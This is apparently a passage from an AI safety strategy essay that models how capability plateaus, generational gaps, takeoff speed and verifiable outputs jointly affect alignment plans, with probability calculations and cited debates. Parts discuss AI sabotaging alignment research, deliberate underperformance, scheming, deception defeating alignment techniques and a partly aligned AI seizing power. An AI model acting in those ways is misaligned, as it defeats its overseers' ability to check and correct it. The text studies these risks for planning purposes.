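This competitive pressure makes a plateau less likely, because several companies look for a way past any obstacle and only one has to find it. It also speeds up takeoff and leaves less time to test each model. Generational gaps are the exception, because a company that expects a rival's release soon has a reason to release a modest improvement now. Competition can therefore make successive public models more alike, while leaving researchers less time for each. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, expected models that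 significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment to arrive every couple of weeks.

Rivals also limit what any one company can gain by waiting. If the leader is two weeks ahead and pauses for six, the runner-up takes the lead after two weeks and the frontier keeps moving. The pause delays the frontier by

$$\min(\text{length of pause},\ \text{lead over the nearest rival}),$$

assuming that the rival carries on at the same speed. If both pause for six weeks, the frontier waits for six weeks, unless a third developer is close behind.

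A larger lead would let a company pause for longer, but gaining one speeds up the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to spread good safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers still badly inadequate. The benefit of the strategy depends on whether rivals copy the racing or the safety practices more, and neither author measures this.

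Amodei wants limits on the pace of AI development to apply to everyone. He proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* raises two practical doubts. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot show little sign of slowing.

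Lambert's doubt is partly about secrecy, which competition encourages. Companies need to see one another's progress to trust a common limit, but McCandlish withheld details of Anthropic's speed-up because they might help rivals accelerate. Evaluators working inside each company could confirm that it has kept to a limit without publishing how its models improve. METR's assessment came close to this, but the public still had to take its most important conclusions on trust.

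## Planning when conditions may fail singly or together

Nobody has measured the correlation between any two of the four conditions. A planner can still judge the probable direction of each link and how good the evidence is.

### The six links

The signs in this table are judgements.

| Pair | Likely sign | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau and small gaps | Weakly positive | Successors differ little while ability is flat, but unused chips or ideas can cause a jump afterwards | Fair for the flat period, weak for what follows |
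| Plateau and slow takeoff | Weakly positive | A chip shortage can cause both, though an early plateau may only delay a fast takeoff | Weak, mostly argument |
| Plateau and verifiable outputs | Weakly negative | When one method stalls, developers can train on tasks that machines can check | Fair, from the turn to reinforcement learning |
| Small gaps and slow takeoff | Positive | Less progress per year means smaller steps, unless new models also become rarer | Good as arithmetic, with few real cases |
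| Small gaps and verifiable outputs | Positive | A model can check a successor that is only slightly stronger | Fair for mathematics and code, weak for alignment research |
| Slow takeoff and verifiable outputs | Negative | Tasks that machines can check are easier to automate, including parts of AI research | Fair for what machines can check, weak for what only people can judge |

The three conditions that concern pace tend to support one another. Verifiable outputs are positively linked only to small gaps, and both negative links involve verifiable outputs.

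The strength of the negative link with slow takeoff depends on how much of AI research machines can check. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt calls this research "pretty verifiable". Someone trying to reach a given training loss twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering. Greenblatt expects something like four or five years of progress in a single year once AI matches the top human experts in the field.

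Patel, the interviewer, objected that AI had proved many specific results in mathematics but had not produced anything like group theory, and that AI research also needs new ways of thinking. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallower subject, in which big ideas are easy to explain once someone has them. He conceded that AI still lacks a feel for which experiments will work. No quick test can score that skill, so the link is probably weaker than his phrase "pretty verifiable" suggests.

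### A calculation with mixed signs

The one-factor model can't represent a mixture of positive and negative links that all come from a single shared cause acting in one direction. With three conditions, a planner can give each pair its own correlation and still get an exact answer. Take slow takeoff (*S*), small gaps (*G*) and verifiable outputs (*V*), each with probability 0.5, and let each hold when a normally distributed score is above zero. The chance that all three hold is

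$$P=\frac18+\frac{\arcsin\rho_{SG}+\arcsin\rho_{GV}+\arcsin\rho_{SV}}{4\pi}.$$

The formula follows from a known result for two conditions, which both hold with probability

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

Reversing the sign of every score turns "all hold" into "all fail" without changing any correlation, so both have probability *P*. The chance that at least one condition holds is therefore 1 − *P*. It also equals the sum of the three single probabilities, minus the sum of the three pair probabilities, plus *P*. Equating the two expressions and solving for *P* gives the formula. With four conditions, *P* cancels and the equation can't be solved for it, so the example leaves out the plateau.

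Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between slow takeoff and small gaps, 0.4 between small gaps and verifiable outputs, and −0.4 between slow takeoff and verifiable outputs. These numbers are invented to match the signs in the table. All three conditions then hold with probability 0.18, compared with 0.125 if they were independent. If the last correlation were +0.4, the probability would be 0.24. The negative correlation removes about two-fifths of the gain that the two positive correlations would produce alone.

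A correlation of −0.4 is close to the lowest possible value. Given the other two correlations, it can't fall below about −0.49, because slow takeoff and verifiable outputs both tend to accompany small gaps, which limits how negatively they can correlate with each other.

The three conditions also differ in how well the other two predict them. If takeoff is slow and outputs are verifiable, gaps are small with probability 0.96. But if takeoff is slow and gaps are small, the chance of verifiable outputs is still 0.5, because the correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel. On these numbers, knowing that takeoff is slow and gaps are small doesn't help a planner predict whether people can check the work.

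### When one condition fails

In the same example, there is a 0.32 probability that exactly one of the three conditions fails. That condition is verifiable outputs in 54% of these cases, slow takeoff in 43%, and small gaps in under 3%. The small-gaps condition rarely fails alone because it is positively linked to both of the others.

The plateau is the least harmful condition to lose. Without it, a substantially stronger model arrives sooner, which shortens the interval *T*, but slow takeoff can also supply time, and small gaps reduce the alignment requirement *L*. The first sign that the plateau had ended would be higher scores from fully trained models. Pretraining loss would be a poor guide, since OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. By the end of 2026, scores showed that the plateau had failed. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably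 improving about twice as fast as before.

If takeoff is fast, *T* shrinks for every generation, and any shortfall carries over to the next. Smaller gaps can make up for this only up to a certain speed. Verifiable outputs help more, because AI could then do much of the alignment research while people checked it. In Greenblatt's estimate, by contrast, people rely on an aligned AI to do decades of research within weeks. The first signs of a fast takeoff would appear inside AI companies, as shorter intervals between finished models and a growing share of research tasks that AI completes without help. Outsiders would learn of them only if the companies published these figures or let evaluators in.

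A large gap between model generations raises *L*, probably out of proportion to its size, and lowers *p*, because the older model becomes worse at checking the newer one. Slow takeoff compensates if researchers can prepare in advance, but some problems exist only in the stronger model. Proofs and other outputs that a machine can check would be least affected. Developers could catch this failure early by planting subtle errors in the new model's work and counting how many the old model finds. A sudden drop in that number could reveal a failure that an average over many benchmarks would not show.

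Alignment can also degrade even when the capability gap between each AI and the next stays small. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* criticises OpenAI's plan to have each AI align a slightly stronger one as "a large game of telephone", in which flaws pass from model to model and the aligning model is always at a disadvantage. If each step preserved 95% of what people intended and nothing restored the rest, about 60% would remain after ten steps. People can repair the loss between steps only if they can detect it, so this plan needs verifiable outputs as well as small gaps.

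No other condition makes up for losing verifiable outputs. Productivity *p* falls towards zero on tasks that nobody can judge, however long the interval. This failure is also hard to notice, because approved results keep arriving. Signs of this failure might include experts disagreeing about the same result, later checks overturning accepted findings, or reviewers missing deliberately planted errors. A model that sabotages the research would make matters worse. Anthropic wants to deal with sabotage and deliberate underperformance soon, because models capable of both would also be the first to run important alignment projects by themselves.

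### Techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that extra alignment techniques add no protection if they always fail together. This matters for a planner who might try to make up for a failed condition by using several techniques at once.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven circumstances that might defeat them. Two of those circumstances correspond closely to failed conditions: extreme or sudden growth in capability, and tasks that are not much easier to evaluate than to perform. Four techniques are vulnerable to both:

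- training on human ratings
- training on AI ratings
- weak-to-strong generalization
- debate

Debate and training on human ratings break down when AI gets too far beyond people, while the other two methods break down when a model gets too far beyond its AI supervisor. A developer who used all four methods would still have little protection if these gaps widened and checking became hard at the same time.

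Representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to neither problem, but it may fail if a model learns to deceive early in training. Iterated amplification also avoids both problems. In this method, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the AI being trained then learns from the combined result. This is so expensive that Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way.

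They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because the only case in which both clearly fail is when an AI generalises dangerously from its alignment training. Nobody knows whether the combination works in practice. Their ratings come from theoretical analysis, which they call exploratory, so the ratings are more useful for spotting shared weaknesses than for estimating risk.

### The case for planning around favourable worlds

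Some planners respond to poor odds by concentrating on the possible worlds in which their work could succeed. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the mathematical case for this. One character explains that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add a fixed number of percentage points. Multiplying the odds by five raises a 15% chance to 47%, but it raises a one-in-a-million chance only to five in a million and a 99% chance only to 99.8%. Work therefore raises the chance of success most where the outcome is in doubt, so someone who thinks failure is likely should look for possible worlds that are better than they expect.

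*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* draws an analogy with the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will lose if they only try to minimise losses, so a good player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if they will draw one. The essay argues that any plan for surviving advanced AI probably needs several things to go right. If so, it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. For example, alignment researchers could improve methods that need small gaps while other people try to keep the gaps small.

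The choice of which situation to plan for depends on how likely each one is and how much effort would achieve in it. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* compares two products: the probability that alignment is hard times the value people could secure in that case, and the same product for easy alignment. In the mixed-sign example, this approach gives a less obvious answer than "plan for the best case". Suppose the chance of success is 50% when all three conditions hold, 20% when one fails and 2% when more fail, and that a research programme could double the odds in any one of these situations.

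| Situation | Probability | Success without the programme | Success with it | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.18 | 50% | 66.7% | 2.9 points |
| Exactly one fails | 0.32 | 20% | 33.3% | 4.3 points |
| Two or three fail | 0.50 | 2% | 3.9% | 1.0 point |

The programme achieves the most in a world where all the conditions hold, but preparing for a single failure achieves more overall, because a single failure is nearly twice as likely as none.

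### The case against

Every assumption shrinks the set of worlds that a plan covers. In the MIRI dialogue, a character who is losing an argument proposes to assume that the pessimist is wrong, since she can't win otherwise. The pessimist replies that someone might make one such unlikely assumption in a lifetime, but that anyone who does so repeatedly ends up planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real.

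People may also stop noticing that they have made an assumption. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* describes Yudkowsky's complaint about planners who say that everyone is doomed if their assumption is false, so they may as well accept it. He thinks it is worse when planners persuade themselves that the assumption was never doubtful. Writing assumptions down is a partial remedy. Google DeepMind's safety plan has a section that lists its assumptions, including that capabilities improve smoothly with respect to some inputs. In AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Albanie, who contributed mostly to that section, says it helped him to work through how plausible he found each argument and where he was unsure. He distinguishes examining the case for such an assumption from stating it loosely in conversation.

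A plan can also do harm in scenarios it ignores. Commenters on the card-game essay pointed out that a Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways to survive advanced AI. Someone who pursues the few ways they can think of may ruin other ways without realising it. It is also easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. The essay's author accepted the concern but thought that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, and that a shortage of good plans was the larger problem.

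The possible harm makes the sign of a single link important. Suppose a company speeds up its models so that they can help with alignment research. If all three conditions hold, this raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, and otherwise it lowers the chance by 5. With a correlation of −0.4 between slow takeoff and verifiable outputs, the expected effect is

$$0.176\times20-0.824\times5\approx-0.6\text{ points}.$$

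With a correlation of +0.4, it is about +1.0. Two planners who disagree only about how these two conditions are linked could disagree about whether the company should go ahead.

### What surviving one failure is worth

A plan that works when at least two of the three conditions hold succeeds with probability 0.5, whatever the correlations. The example is symmetric, so "at least two hold" is as likely as "at least two fail", and exactly one of these must be true. But few real plans could work without verifiable outputs. A more realistic plan needs verifiable outputs and either slow takeoff or small gaps.

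| Correlation between slow takeoff and verifiable outputs | Plan needs all three | Needs verifiable outputs and one other | Needs any two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The other two correlations stay at 0.6 and 0.4 in every row. In the first row, the plan that can do without one of the pace conditions is nearly twice as likely to have its requirements met as the plan that requires every condition.

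Flexible plans usually have drawbacks. A plan with backup checks spreads people more thinly, and a method that tolerates large gaps may make the resulting AI less useful. In the first row, the plan that can lose any one condition is the better choice if it works at least 35% as reliably as the strict plan when each plan has the conditions it needs. For the plan that must keep verifiable outputs, the break-even point is 54%. Flexibility helps less when the conditions are likely to hold. If each condition had a probability of 0.9 and they were independent, the strict plan would have what it needs 73% of the time, and the plan that can lose any one condition would have what it needs 97% of the time. The more flexible plan would then have to be at least 75% as reliable as the strict one to be the better choice.

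These comparisons are a reason to spend on whatever could replace a missing condition. Verifiable outputs are the condition most likely to fail alone and the hardest to replace, so the most valuable backup would be a method that doesn't depend on judging each output, such as a technique that keeps working as models improve. Developers could also agree in advance to stop when planted errors start going undetected, using one of the pacing measures already under discussion. Stopping would prevent unchecked work from shaping the next model, though it wouldn't restore verifiability.

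### Whether all the conditions would be enough

All of this assumes that labour-intensive alignment can succeed in favourable circumstances. Joe Rogero argues that it can't in *Against Muddling Through*, an October 2025 essay series directed mainly at plans in which AI does most of the alignment work. He thinks that good values are a smaller target than intelligence and harder to hit, and that today's language models are badly misaligned. He also doubts that any AI would be smart enough to solve alignment but not smart enough to rebel, because an AI that spent years of subjective time studying the motives of AI systems would notice that its own motives differ from its developers'.

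The argument of Rogero's most relevant to the four conditions is that progress on alignment doesn't compensate for higher capabilities. He argues that an AI that is 10% or 15% aligned is still opposed to its developers, since it could get more of what it wants by seizing power. The outcome then depends on whether it can. With small gaps, AI would gain that ability in smaller steps, and with slow takeoff it would gain it later, but neither would change the result. Verifiable outputs would help little if, as he also argues, AI companies lack the tools to correct course. He predicts that docile, brilliant AI will not arrive before people solve alignment.

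A planner who gives this view even odds should halve every probability of success in the earlier comparisons. The ranking of the plans stays the same, because each loses half its value. But work that doesn't depend on alignment succeeding, such as preventing anyone from building dangerously capable AI, becomes more attractive.

Greenblatt, whose hypothetical examples the essays criticise, replied in the comments. He agreed that an AI able to take over all safety research could probably also seize power if it were misaligned, but denied that it would have to share human values completely. It would need to avoid scheming and to pursue what people intend, even on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. He considers this much easier to achieve in an AI only just capable enough to do the research than in a vastly superhuman one. Weaker systems could do some of the work of aligning the AI that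 takes over the research.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* concludes that people should hand over the work to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, implementation and strategy. These AIs must be good at aligning their successors, buying time and making strategic decisions, and must not be secretly scheming. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely.

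Rogero and Greenblatt disagree about whether an imperfectly aligned AI can be safe enough to improve its successor, and experiments so far can't settle the question. Tom Reed notes in a summary of an interview on superintelligence that all the evidence for companies' alignment plans comes from models that are still subhuman in important respects. Neither Rogero's case against partial alignment nor Greenblatt's case that it can be enough includes a measurement showing who is right. Greenblatt's standard also includes good behaviour on tasks that are hard to check. So even if partial alignment is enough, people have to find out whether an AI has it, and more time or smaller gaps will help them only if they know what evidence to look for.
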